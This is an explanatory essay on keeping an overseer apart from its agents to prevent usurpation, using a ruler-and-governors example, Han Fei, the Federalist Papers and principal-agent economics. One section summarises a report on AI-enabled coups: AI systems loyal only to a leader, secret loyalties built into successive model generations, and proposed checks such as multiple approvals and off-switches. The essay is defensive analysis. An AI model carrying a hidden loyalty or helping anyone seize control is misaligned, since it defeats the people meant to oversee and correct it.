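# Keeping an Overseer Apart from the Agents It Directs: Protection against Usurpation and Its Costs

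## What does it mean to isolate an overseer from its agents?

Isolating an overseer means deliberately limiting its contact with the agents it oversees. An agent here is a person, organisation or AI system that acts with delegated power on behalf of a principal, the person or body with the right to direct that power. The overseer can observe the agents and correct or stop them. It may be the principal or an inspector, auditor or manager who works for the principal. Isolation is a safeguard against usurpation, in which agents take over the control they hold on someone else's behalf.

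The arguments for and against isolating an overseer from its agents come from several fields rather than a single founding text. In political thought the agents are ministers and generals, in economics they are employees and contractors, and in security engineering they are programs. More recent arguments come from AI safety. The terms differ between fields, so a small constructed example will help define them.

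Suppose a ruler has three provinces. She cannot be in all of them, so she appoints a governor to each, gives him 1,000 soldiers and lets him collect the taxes. She keeps a guard of 1,500 in the capital. A secretary opens the governors' letters, summarises them for her and writes out her orders to them.

The ruler is the principal, and she is also the overseer because nobody else checks what the governors do. The governors and the secretary are all agents, and the secretary is also a gatekeeper because he controls what reaches the ruler and what leaves her. Her control over the provinces is delegated control, meaning that the governors use the soldiers and the money but she keeps the right to tell them how. She could decide everything herself instead, but the provinces might then adapt more slowly. Persuasion's *Valuing the Deep State, Part IV* cites reports that Vladimir Putin gave operational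 orders to his own army, and blames that centralised system for the inability of local Russian officers to respond to changes on the ground.

### Open seizure and quiet transfer

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), called usurpation "a kind of domestic conquest", in which someone inside the country comes to possess what another person has a right to. He added that usurpation by itself changes who rules but not the forms or rules of government.

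Open seizure clearly fits this definition. The northern and eastern governors march on the capital with 2,000 soldiers and defeat the guard, and one of them takes the throne.

Usurpation can also involve less change than Locke described, because the ruler may keep her office. Suppose her secretary notices that she signs whatever he puts in front of her. He begins to word his summaries so that only one answer looks sensible. Later he drafts her answers before she has read the summaries. After some years, the ruler still has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but the secretary has real authority, the effective control over the outcome. It would be hard to say when she lost power, and she may not know that she has.

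These two forms call for different defences. Stopping marching governors depends on the balance of soldiers and on whether the governors can plan together. Soldiers are useless against the secretary, because he never does anything the guard could recognise as an attack.

### The guardianship dilemma

Suppose a neighbouring state can field 4,000 soldiers, and the larger army always wins. With 1,000 soldiers under each of her three governors and 1,500 in the guard, the ruler can field 4,500 and hold the frontier. But any two governors together can beat the guard. To be safe from all three, she would have to keep each below 500 soldiers, which would leave the country with fewer than 3,000 in total, and it would lose to the neighbour. A bigger guard would not solve the problem, because its captain is an agent too.

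The guardianship dilemma is that agents strong enough to protect a principal are also strong enough to replace it. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, calls this the central concern of civil–military relations theory. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, open with Machiavelli's remark that a prince cannot trust able mercenary captains and that the others ruin him anyway. They report that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. But they think the dilemma as usually posed is flawed, because officers who overthrow a ruler must then face her enemies themselves.

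Democracies have the same problem in a longer chain. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes a nested delegation in which the public delegates to the government and the government delegates to the armed forces, making the government both the public's agent and the armed forces' principal.

Isolation offers little protection against an agent who betrays a ruler by doing nothing, such as a governor who keeps his soldiers in barracks while rebels take the capital. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little motive to save the ruler. Isolation is one remedy among many, and McMahon and Slantchev survey others, including rival armed forces, small budgets, officers from favoured groups and a professional culture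 that keeps soldiers out of politics.

### Concentration and isolation are separate choices

Discussions of a remote, all-powerful overseer tend to conflate two questions. The first is how many overseers hold control. Concentration means giving one overseer, instead of several, the power to command and stop agents. The second is how much contact an overseer has with the agents. The ruler's country could combine any answer to one question with any answer to the other.

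| | Much contact with the governors | Little contact with the governors |
|---|---|---|
| **One overseer** | The ruler tours the provinces and dines with each governor | The ruler stays in a closed palace and reads accounts in a fixed form |
| **Several overseers** | A council of five hears the governors in person and votes | A council of five votes behind closed doors and meets no governor |

The two choices affect each other. The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1990) attribute the drawbacks of central authority to the misuse that its existence makes possible, and they distinguish misuse that the decision-maker initiates from misuse that others persuade them to commit. If a park commissioner turns an empty lot into a park because his cousin owns the building next door, keeping him away from petitioners would not help, since the idea was his own. But where the danger comes from petitioners,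 concentrating power increases it, because a governor who wants a favour needs to win over only one person instead of three out of five. So a country that concentrates power has more reason to isolate whoever holds it, though this does not settle whether it should concentrate power in the first place.

### Four channels of contact

Designing an overseer's isolation requires a more precise term than "contact", because the ruler and her agents interact through four channels: reports going up, persuasion and favours going up, commands going down, and talk among the agents. She can narrow each channel separately, and narrowing each has its own drawbacks.

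**Reports.** The ruler learns about harvests, tax receipts and the frontier from letters. A northern governor who wants more soldiers has a reason to report bandits. Milgrom and Roberts point out that decision makers often rely for information on the people their decisions affect. Their example is the United States Congress, which depends on the armed forces for the facts behind military budgets and cannot tell apart rivalry between the services, personal ambition and real concern for national security. Even if Congress knew everyone's motives, they add, it would still have to infer what the officers know.

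A ruler who stops reading letters won't be fooled by reports of invented bandits, but she won't learn about real ones from letters either. She could instead refuse letters from only some senders. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, a paper in economic theory, considers interested parties who disclose facts selectively and for whom reporting is costly. They typically never reveal everything, and the decision-maker can sometimes reach a better outcome by barring one of them from reporting.

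**Persuasion and favours.** Isolation is awkward in practice because the same message usually carries both information and influence. The governor's letter about bandits, for example, is also a plea for troops. Milgrom and Roberts use the term "influence costs" for the time and ingenuity that people spend on swaying a decision, the worse decisions that result, and the losses from whatever an organisation does to prevent this.

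A ruler who reads her governors' letters may be unable to ignore their pleading, for a reason Milgrom and Roberts explain. Suppose she promises the richest province to whichever governor collects the most tax. When the post falls vacant, the tax is already in, and she would do better to appoint the governor with the best training and credentials. The governors foresee that she will have good reason to break her promise and will be free to do so, so they build up their credentials and neglect tax collection. One remedy that Milgrom and Roberts consider is to limit communication with the people whom a decision affects, since a ruler who never hears a plea cannot give in to it. They acknowledge that this leads to bad decisions, made without information that somebody had.

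Favours matter most when the overseer is not the principal. An inspector whom a ruler sends to the provinces, for example, may come to serve the governors because of bribes, persuasion, threats or sympathy. This is called capture. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models it in a factory with an owner, an engineer and a worker. The worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the engineer checks a sample and reports to the owner, who sees only that the pieces arrive. If the owner can monitor all payments, a fixed wage for the engineer is enough, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer understates the faults. In this extreme case, the owner learns nothing and would do better not to hire the engineer.

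The secret rewards are seldom cash, because cash payments are too easy to prove. Tirole mentions workers who spare their foreman trouble and defence contractors who later give jobs to the officials they dealt with. Such bargains are easier to enforce the longer the two sides deal with each other, so he expects organisations to move their supervisors around and to bring in outside consultants, who cost more and often see less. Adding another inspector does not solve the problem, because someone must then oversee that inspector. Tirole raises this question ("Who will take care of the caretakers?") about police forces that police the police.

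**Commands.** The ruler can also limit her own discretion by fixing the tax rate in law, filling posts by seniority and telling the governors to disregard any order that departs from the rules. Nobody then gains by flattering her about taxes, and the governors will disregard any order the secretary forges that breaks the rules. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, recommends limiting discretion especially for decisions that redistribute a great deal between individuals but matter little to the organisation as a whole. Deciding who gets which province may be such a decision, but deciding whether to send troops to a broken frontier is not.

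The drawback is rigidity. The fixed tax is still due after a flood, and the governor is like Tirole's office clerk, who applies a rule to an applicant's case even though he agrees that it shouldn't apply. If the ruler closes the channel altogether, she can no longer dismiss or stop a governor, so she is no longer an overseer in any useful sense.

A resolution not to interfere is also weaker than it sounds. Milgrom and Roberts describe how the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive insisted on one standard of pay for everyone. Within a year, 34 percent of Houston's managers and 25 percent of its explorationists had left. One acquisition proves little, but it shows how the power to intervene can do damage even when its holder has resolved not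 to use it.

**Talk among the agents.** No single governor can beat the guard, so a governor considering a march on the palace needs a partner. If all letters between provinces must pass through the palace, he cannot look for one without revealing his plan to the ruler. Three governors form only three pairs, which the ruler might manage to watch. Ten governors form forty-five pairs, but if their letters all pass through the palace, the ruler has only ten lines to watch.

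Delegation Risk Framework's *Organizational Isolation*, an undated project website and not a strong authority, calls this arrangement hub-and-spoke and applies it to AI agents, which exchange messages only through a coordinator that logs them all. In the ruler's country, an eastern governor who sees the neighbour's army gathering must write to the capital and wait for the ruler to warn the north. According to the site, the hub is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Agents who cannot share information directly also miss things, as when the CIA and the FBI each held pieces of information before the attacks of September 2001 that nobody combined. People also find ways round such barriers, through friendships outside work or subtle signals such as the timing of an action.

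Closing the channel between the governors has another drawback. An open seizure of power becomes harder but a quiet one easier, because all their letters now pass through the secretary, who becomes the only person who knows what everyone is saying.

Since the channels are separate, the ruler can close some and leave others open. One such arrangement is one-way observation, in which the overseer sees the agents but they cannot address or influence her. She might count the grain barges from a tower instead of asking the governors about the harvest. She would still get some of the information without hearing the governors plead, at least until they learned about the tower and began sending barges to mislead her.

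### How this differs from the separation of powers

The more familiar protection against usurpation is the separation of powers. Heritage Foundation's *A Note on the Separation of Powers* describes the American version, in which a legislature makes the laws, an executive carries them out and courts resolve disputes, each as a separate branch. Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Separation of Powers* quotes James Madison's argument in *Federalist* No. 51 that the best security against a gradual concentration of these powers is to give the heads of each branch the means and personal motives to resist the others.

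That scheme divides power among branches, which can resist one another only if they have dealings with each other and know what the others are doing. Isolation restricts such contact, but it can leave all the power in one place. The ruler in the closed palace makes the laws, carries them out and judges the disputes, and her safety depends on the governors being unable to reach her or one another. Madison treated this concentration of powers as the danger, but it is part of her defence.

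The two also differ in whom they protect. Miller and Whitford (2016) begin a chapter of *Above Politics* with another passage from the same essay, in which Madison says that a government must first be enabled to control the governed and then obliged to control itself. Isolating the overseer helps with a version of the first task, since it keeps the ruler in command of her governors. It does nothing for the second, so it doesn't protect a province that suffers under the ruler herself.

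## Is control safer with one overseer or with several?

Suppose the ruler of the three provinces dies and her heir is six years old. Until he grows up, the country must appoint either one regent or three to oversee the governors in his name. The heir is now the principal. The regents oversee the governors for him, but they are also his agents, since they hold power that belongs to him. The country therefore faces two risks of usurpation, by the governors against the regents and by the regents against the heir.

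### The case for one

During the debate over the proposed United States Constitution, Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 70* (1788) that a single person should head the executive. He thought one person acts faster, more decisively and more secretly than a group. He pointed out that Rome had often given a dictator absolute power, partly to defeat ambitious men who wanted to become tyrants. If two governors march on the capital, three regents may still be arguing when one would already have closed the gates.

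He also argued that shared power makes it hard to know whom to blame. New York's governor filled public offices together with a council, and some of the appointments were scandalous. The governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public could not tell who was responsible. An investigator would have had to learn who had said what in private from people who might be colluding to hide it.

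Hamilton also did not think that a small council offered much protection against usurpation. The proposed councils had between six and twelve members, few enough for "an artful leader" to unite them, and together they would have more influence than any one member alone. He cited the decemvirs, ten men who held power in Rome, and thought their joint usurpation more dangerous than one by any single member would have been. He argued that the public watches a single person more closely and suspects him sooner.

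Even Madison, who is usually associated with dividing power, partly agreed. Pennsylvania's executive had unusually many members and had often breached the state constitution. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison suggested that the members took more risks because none of them was individually responsible. But he also attributed many of the breaches to the war and most of the others to the legislature's wishes, so Pennsylvania is weak evidence that having more members led to the breaches.

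Hamilton's argument assumes that somebody above the overseer can watch and remove him. He made an exception for England, where the king answered to nobody. He thought it wise for the king to have a council whose members answered to the nation for their advice, although the king could ignore it. A sole regent whom nobody can dismiss is more like that king than like an American president. Isolation may make this worse, because a closed palace that keeps out the governors can also keep out the public. The Chinese philosopher Han Fei, who advised rulers never to share the powers of reward and punishment, wanted to protect the ruler and did not have in mind a public that could watch and remove him.

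### How agents gain from having several overseers

An agent who answers to several principals, which economists call common agency, may be able to play them off against one another. Suppose the three regents can dismiss a governor only if all of them agree. The eastern governor keeps a third of the taxes he collects, and two of the regents want him gone. The third wants a wall along the frontier, so the governor starts building one and keeps his post. He would also benefit if each regent could command him alone, because he would receive contradictory orders and could obey whichever he liked best.

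The United States Congress has a version of this problem. After the attacks of September 2001, a national commission urged it to give each chamber a single committee for homeland security. Instead, 108 committees and subcommittees came to oversee the Department of Homeland Security. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, studied whether such arrangements weaken Congress. They asked 6,690 federal administrators and programme managers to take a survey, and 2,225 of them, from 128 agencies, answered at least part of it. Respondents rated how much influence various groups had over their agency's policy. The researchers then compared each respondent's ratings for Congress and the White House on a scale from −4 (total domination by Congress) to +4 (total domination by the White House).

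Congress had less influence relative to the White House where more committees were involved. Clinton and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. A president can act alone, but committees need time to coordinate a response. The committees may also disagree, which lets an agency protect itself by siding with the members of Congress who share its preferences. Or each committee may leave the work to the others.

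The study can't show which of these reasons matters most. It relies on officials' perceptions during 2007 and 2008, when a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president. It also compares Congress with the president, so it does not show that the agencies became freer. Some of the influence Congress lost may have gone to the White House, which would mean a single overseer gained at the expense of a divided one.

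Several overseers can lose control even if they want the same thing. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, shows this with a model of two legislative committees and one agency. The agency carries out a project at a cost D = θ − ξ, where θ is the project's underlying cost and ξ is the agency's effort to reduce it. The committees see only D, so an agency with an easy project can pretend it is difficult and make little effort.

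The committees offer rewards for keeping the cost down. Let e(ξ) be what effort costs the agency, and let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of the project's cost that the two committees bear. F is the probability that the underlying cost is θ or less, and f is the corresponding density. The agency's effort then satisfies:

- if the committees act as one: e′(ξ) = s₁ + s₂ − (F/f) e″(ξ)
- if they act separately: e′(ξ) = s₁ + s₂ − 2(F/f) e″(ξ)

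The left-hand side rises with effort, so a larger subtraction on the right means less effort. The subtraction arises because strong rewards also overpay agencies that exaggerate their difficulties, and a committee accepts less effort to reduce that overpayment. Two separate committees each accept less effort for this reason and ignore the harm to the other, so the term doubles.

If the committees knew θ, the term would disappear and two committees would do as well as one. Either committee can learn θ by auditing, but the other would learn the result too. Suppose an audit always succeeds, costs 15 and is worth 10 to each committee (the numbers are mine, to illustrate Gailmard's result). A single overseer with both committees' interests would gain 20, so it would pay for the audit. Neither committee will spend 15 to gain 10, so nobody audits. The problem arises only when the audit costs between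 10 and 20, since one committee would pay for a cheaper audit by itself and a more expensive one would cost more than it is worth to both.

Letting the overseers see each other's work may help. In a related model by the economist Khalil and his co-authors, principals monitor very little when they cannot coordinate their monitoring or verify each other's, and may even monitor too much when they can.

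### The case for several

The simplest reason to have several overseers is that one may notice what another misses. Clinton and colleagues cite earlier scholars who argued that overlapping committees catch more wrongdoing, as long as they are independent and do not work at cross-purposes.

Madison's argument was about restraining power, however many people hold it. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), he defined tyranny as the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, "whether of one, a few or many". By this definition, three regents who together hold every power are no safer than one. In his next essay, he quoted Thomas Jefferson's complaint that all power in Virginia had ended up with the legislature, and that 173 despots would be as oppressive as one.

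Critics of the proposed constitution cited the French philosopher Montesquieu to argue that it mixed branches it should have kept apart. Madison replied that Montesquieu objected only to one body holding the whole power of two branches. In Britain, which Montesquieu admired, the king could veto any law but could not make one alone, and he appointed judges but could not try cases. Madison called such limited involvement "partial agency". Even the American states whose constitutions declared the branches separate allowed some of it.

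Madison also argued that some overlap was necessary, because written limits ("parchment barriers") were not enough on their own. Virginia's constitution required the three branches to be separate, but the executive and the judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Citing Jefferson, Madison reports that the legislature began to decide court cases and direct the executive. It could put its decisions in the form of laws, and nobody was in a position to resist.

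So giving each of the three regents one province and no say over the other two would not help, because it would produce three sole overseers, none of whom could stop another. It may well prevent quarrels. Hamilton noted that Rome's two consuls avoided them by dividing the government in roughly this way, with one staying in Rome while the other commanded in distant provinces.

To restrain one another, the regents need some power over each other's decisions and enough independence to use it. Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), wanted the members of each branch of government to have as little say as possible in the appointment or pay of the members of the others. Applied to the regents, this selective isolation would limit the favours they can do each other but leave them able to block each other's orders.

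### When the overseer is the usurper

A sole regent gives outsiders only one person to capture, and he could also decide to keep the throne without being bribed.

In the past he would have needed help. Soldiers would have had to obey him and officials to carry out his orders, and the economist Roger Myerson argues that rulers whom nobody can check find it hard to make promises that such supporters will believe. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could free a leader from this dependence in three ways:

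- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- The head of an AI company could tell its systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on until an army was using systems that he controlled.
- A few people could keep for themselves AI that is better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

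If this is right, AI soldiers that never disobeyed a ruler would free her from the guardianship dilemma, but they would also never refuse an illegal order. Forethought regards such refusals as a crucial check on power throughout history.

The report warns in particular about governments merging AI development into a single national project. The government and the armed forces would then depend on one supplier, so a secret loyalty or a security flaw could affect all their systems at once. Outsiders would know too little to check the project's work. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the auditing might share the secret loyalty.

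One rule that Forethought's report proposes is that no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought suggests two ways to arrange this. One is to put small groups of weapons under different officers, so that a general can control large numbers of them only through human subordinates. The other is to let large groups act together but require several people to approve their orders, with more approvals for larger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders. The report adds that the most important step may be for many independent groups to test such systems in a wide range of situations before anyone deploys them. It also recommends that the armed forces buy from several suppliers and that people have a remote off-switch that works regardless of what the AI has learned. For AI companies, it recommends outside audits for secret loyalties and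 training that makes AI systems follow the law.

Forethought's April 2025 report is a forecast with illustrative scenarios, about AI it described as far beyond the systems of the time. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, though it thinks some would survive, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces technically. It also concedes that a single project might reduce other risks by easing the race between developers and making theft harder. It recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary for such reasons, and building in checks if it happens.

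### Different rules for commanding and halting

To illustrate how much protection three overseers give, using hypothetical numbers, suppose each regent has a 0.1 probability of being corrupt, independently of the others. A corrupt regent would give the governors orders that serve himself or a briber instead of the heir.

With one regent, the chance of a corrupt command is 10%. If there are three and any of them can command alone, the country is safe only if all three are honest. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance of a corrupt command rises to 27.1%. If all three must agree, it falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

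Now suppose the governors are doing something dangerous and a regent has to stop them in time. Each regent has a 10% chance of being unavailable, perhaps because he is ill or travelling. A single regent would halt them in time in 90% of cases. If there are three regents and all must agree to a halt, it succeeds in 72.9% of cases. If any one of the three can order it, the halt fails only when all three are unavailable, so it succeeds in 99.9% of cases.

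The best rule for commands is therefore the worst for halts, and vice versa. Requiring two of the three regents to agree for both would be a reasonable compromise, with a 2.8% chance of a corrupt command and a 97.2% chance of a timely halt, both better than with a single regent. But the country could use a different rule for each, requiring all three regents to agree to a command and letting any one of them order a halt. The British king's position in Madison's account was somewhat similar, since he could stop any law by himself but needed others to make one.

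Each rule has a drawback that these figures leave out. Requiring unanimity also holds up good commands. If honesty and availability are independent, a regent is both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and all three are honest and available only 53.1% of the time. Unanimity may be acceptable for changing the succession, but it is a bad rule for sending troops to a broken frontier. This is why Forethought's idea of requiring more approvals for larger changes makes sense.

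Halts can also be abused. There is a 27.1% chance that at least one of the three regents is corrupt, and a neighbouring state planning an invasion would have to bribe only one to stop the army. Madison had a similar worry that an executive with an absolute veto over laws might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A halt by one person is safest where stopping does little harm, such as when a governor wants to recruit more soldiers. The country also needs a rule for ending halts. If all three regents must agree to resume, one corrupt regent can block the government permanently. A halt could instead lapse after a few days unless a second regent confirms it.

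### When the overseers fail together

All of this assumes that the regents fail independently, which they may not. They might all rely on the same secretary, or one rich governor might bribe all three. Suppose half of each regent's risk comes from a shared cause, which corrupts all three with probability 0.05. Otherwise, each is independently corrupt with probability of about 0.053, which keeps his overall risk at 0.1. The same calculation works for absences, where the shared cause might be an epidemic in the capital.

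| | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrupt command, any one can command** | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |
| **Corrupt command, two must agree** | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| **Corrupt command, all must agree** | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| **Timely halt, all must agree** | 72.9% | 80.8% | 90% |
| **Timely halt, two must agree** | 97.2% | 94.2% | 90% |
| **Timely halt, any one can halt** | 99.9% | 95.0% | 90% |

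If half the risk is common to all three regents, a corrupt command under the unanimity rule is about fifty times as likely as it would be with no common risk. Three regents are no safer than one under any rule if all the risk is common.

Hamilton's point about small councils concerns correlation, because an artful leader who unites the members makes several overseers act as one. Forethought's report describes the same danger in military AI. If several suppliers all use AI from one project to design their weapons, whoever controls that project could subvert all of them, so the report recommends that the underlying AI also come from several projects.

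Making the overseers different from each other reduces this danger. Madison wanted to divide the legislature into two chambers with different methods of election and as little connection as their common work allowed. The regents could likewise have separate secretaries and sources of income. They would still need to know who had inspected which province, because otherwise each might leave the inspections to the other two, as the committees do in Gailmard's model.

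## How could distance protect an overseer from its agents?

The fullest early case for keeping an overseer at a distance is in the *Han Feizi*, a collection of Chinese essays from the third century BCE. Its presumed author, Han Fei, belonged to the ruling house of the state of Hán and sought office in Qin, the state that later conquered the others. He died there in 233 BCE after Li Si, a rival at court, entrapped him. Goldin (2013), in the *Introduction* to a volume of studies on Han Fei, accepts most of the *Han Feizi* as his work but warns that he changed what he said to suit his audience, usually a king.

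Goldin compares Han Fei's book to a counsellor who congratulates a new king and tells him that everyone now wants to kill him. A king's wives and sons may also gain from his death, but Han Fei wrote mostly about ministers. States had grown too large for a king to administer in person, so ministers were the one group he could not do without.

### Han Fei's rules

Han Fei first advises a ruler to hide what he wants. *The Way of the Ruler* warns that ministers who know a ruler's desires will pretend to be whatever pleases him. *The Two Handles* gives examples. A king of Chu liked slim waists, and many of his people starved themselves. King Kuai of Yan admired worthy men, so his minister Zizhi claimed that he would refuse the throne if it were offered to him. When the king offered it in 316 BCE, Zizhi accepted and brought the state close to ruin.

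Han Fei says the ruler should also hide his opinions, abilities and sources of information. He lets ministers make all the proposals, takes the credit when they succeed and blames them when they fail. In another chapter, *Wielding Power*, the ruler bars his inner door and looks out into the courtyard from his room, so he can watch without being watched. If a ruler is not "godlike in his isolation", Han Fei writes, his subordinates will find ways to move him.

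The ruler must also keep reward and punishment, the "two handles", in his own hands. A tiger that lent its claws and teeth to a dog would soon have to obey the dog. Tian Chang, a minister in Qi, asked his duke for titles and stipends and passed them on to other ministers, and he used an extra-large measure to give grain to the common people. Both groups came to see him as the source of favours, and in 481 BCE he murdered the duke. In Song, the minister Zihan offered to take over punishments, which people hated, and leave rewards to the ruler. People then feared Zihan, and he was soon able to intimidate the ruler.

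The danger in both stories is that people obey whoever can help or hurt them, whatever his title. But the Song story is doubtful. Goldin knows of no other source for its details, and in an older chronicle Zihan asks to hand out grain during a famine, which is suspiciously close to what Tian Chang did.

Another rule is to appoint one man to each office and forbid the ministers to talk to one another, to prevent cliques. Han Fei thought ministers did not assassinate their ruler only because their cliques were not yet strong enough. Having one man per office also makes it clear whom to punish when something goes wrong.

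Finally, the ruler should assign each minister a task based on the minister's own proposal, then check whether the result matches it. He should punish a minister who achieves less than he promised, but also one who achieves more, because rewarding the second would teach everyone to promise little. The ruler can then judge work he doesn't understand, and he doesn't have to discuss it with anyone.

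Han Fei was willing to accept serious harm to maintain this discipline. When Marquis Zhao of Han fell asleep drunk, the keeper of his hat saw that he was cold and laid a robe over him. When he woke, the marquis punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his duty and the keeper of the hat for exceeding his. He disliked the cold, but he thought it less dangerous than officials doing one another's work. In the country of three provinces, a northern governor who had learned this lesson would watch the neighbour's army enter the eastern province and do nothing.

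### Five ways to block a ruler

*The Way of the Ruler* lists five ways in which ministers can block a ruler, and says what he loses by each:

- They shut him out, and his position loses its effect.
- They control the state's wealth, and he can no longer reward anyone.
- They issue orders as they please, and he loses command.
- They do good deeds in their own names, and he loses his reputation for wisdom.
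- They build up cliques, and he loses his supporters.

A minister can do all of these without attacking the ruler, and together they amount to a quiet form of usurpation. Good deeds are on the list because the gratitude they earn is also a resource, as it was for Tian Chang with his grain.

The first block is awkward for Han Fei, because a ruler behind a barred door is already shut in. The difference is supposed to be whether he or his ministers control the door. *Wielding Power* describes how a ruler who lets his ministers grow too strong finds his own court empty while visitors crowd their gates. But from outside, a ruler who chose seclusion may look much like one whose ministers imposed it, and he may not know himself which he is, as the Second Emperor of Qin later discovered.

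### Did the rules keep rulers alive?

Pines (2013), in *Submerged by Absolute Power*, cites a count of rulers murdered by their subordinates in ancient China. There were well over fifty in the Springs and Autumns period, which he dates from 770 to 453 BCE, and only six in the Warring States period that followed, which ended in 221 BCE. The rate fell from roughly one murder every six years to one every thirty-nine.

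Most of those rulers could not have followed the advice in the *Han Feizi*, because Han Fei died 220 years into the 232-year period and they lived before he wrote anything. They may have followed similar rules, since some of his advice was older. Pines mentions that Shen Buhai, an earlier thinker, had already recommended curbing ministers' power. But the count combines rulers who hid from their ministers with rulers who dined with them, so it can't show whether hiding helped.

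Much else changed between the two periods. The later period had fewer states, and so fewer rulers who could be murdered. Pines describes the earlier rulers as first among equals, whereas the thinkers of the Warring States broadly agreed that a country needed a strong monarch. A ruler with more power over his nobles might be safer whether or not he hid his desires.

The count also leaves out rulers who lost power but survived. A minister who controls everything his ruler reads doesn't need to kill him and may prefer to keep him alive.

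Pines himself uses the figures to ask why Han Fei was so obsessed with murder when it had become rare. He suggests Han Fei may have wanted to frighten rulers into trusting him. He also wonders whether Han Fei had the earlier period in mind, or knew of plots that failed and left no record. If there were many such plots, which nobody can now count, the rules might have been doing some good.

### Why hiding an opinion can produce honest reports

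Han Fei's stories don't show when hiding a ruler's desires makes ministers more honest and when it makes no difference. Economists have since built models of firms that help answer this.

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies a worker whose pay depends on a supervisor's subjective judgement. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the set-up. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine, and already has a rough estimate. An employee can find a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward good work only by paying the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. The employee then has a reason to guess what the boss thinks.

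Suppose the ruler wants to know how many bandits there are in the north. She privately thinks there are 200, but the governor's scouts count 500. She will never learn the true number, so she pays the governor more the closer his report is to her estimate.

If the governor has no idea what the overseer thinks, his best guess of her estimate is his own best guess of the truth, since she is as likely to have erred in one direction as the other. So he reports that guess, 500. If he knows she thinks the number is 200, he reports 200 and need not send out scouts.

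Now suppose he has only a hint, perhaps from a remark that the secretary overheard. If he had no view of his own before he sent out the scouts, and all the errors are independent and normally distributed, his best report is:

report = w × hint + (1 − w) × his own count

where w = (G + R) / (G + R + H)

G, R and H are the variances of the errors in the governor's count, the ruler's estimate and the hint, so a larger value means a less accurate source. If all three are equal, w is two-thirds. With a hint of 200 and a count of 500, the governor reports 300. The ruler trusts the governor's scouts as much as herself, so she averages the reported 300 with her own estimate of 200 and sends enough troops for 250 bandits. If the governor had reported honestly, she would have sent enough for 350.

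The formula supports Han Fei's advice, because w falls to zero as the hint becomes worthless. Since w increases with R, the governor also gives more weight to a hint when the ruler's own estimate is poor. An overseer who knows little therefore has more to lose by revealing her opinions.

All this assumes that the ruler never learns the truth. If she later learned how many bandits there were, she could pay the governor for being right, and he would have no reason to care what she had thought. This is Han Fei's comparison of words with results. It works for a promised harvest, but not for a warning about bandits who may have moved on by the time anyone checks.

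Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that the real problem with yes-men is in government, because a firm full of them loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a government faces no such automatic correction. His argument doesn't refute Prendergast's model, but if he is right, rulers have more reason than managers to hide their opinions.

Another remedy Prendergast found is to give up incentive pay. A governor on a fixed salary gains nothing by agreeing with the ruler or by sending out scouts, so she gets an honest report that may contain little information.

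Hiding an opinion doesn't prevent every kind of slanted advice. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, model an adviser who knows more than the principal about several projects and shares her preferences, except that he gives no weight to what she would gain from rejecting them all. Suppose the governor can recommend a bridge or a drainage scheme, and the ruler may refuse both and keep her money. He knows the drainage is better, but bridges generally look better to people in the capital. He recommends the bridge because he fears she would reject the drainage, and both end up worse off. This can happen even if the ruler has kept her views on this bridge secret, because the governor needs only a general idea of what she is likely to accept.

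### Closing the door to lobbyists

A ruler with no opinions to discover still has favours to give, so she still faces the influence costs that Milgrom and Roberts describe.

Suppose each year the ruler grants one of his three governors the right to tax salt, which is worth 90 gold to the winner. The governors can leave their provinces to plead for it at the palace. Each day of pleading costs a governor 1 gold, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total days the three spend pleading.

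If the other two governors plead for a total of 40 days, a governor who pleads for x days can expect to gain 90x/(x + 40) − x. This is highest when x is 20, so if each of them pleads for 20 days, none has a reason to change. Together they use up 60 days, and each has a one-in-three chance of winning, the same as if all three had stayed at home.

The ruler can save those 60 days by refusing to see anyone and granting the right by rotation. But then she won't learn what the governors would have told her, for example that the eastern governor might need the money to repair a dyke. Refusing to see them is worthwhile if such information is worth less to her than 60 days of their work.

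The argument depends on the governors caring who wins. Milgrom's 1988 paper starts from the observation that employment contracts usually don't compensate people for decisions made after they are hired, and that changing jobs is costly. If the ruler compensated the two losers enough to make them as well off as the winner, no governor would plead, and she could leave the door open and hear about the dyke.

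The ruler must also shut out everyone, including her secretary. If he can still see her and has some say over the salt tax, the governors will plead with him instead. They may spend as much as before, and some of it will now go to gifts that enrich him. This strengthens the secretary, whom the ruler has more reason to fear than the governors.

### How ignorance can make a threat credible

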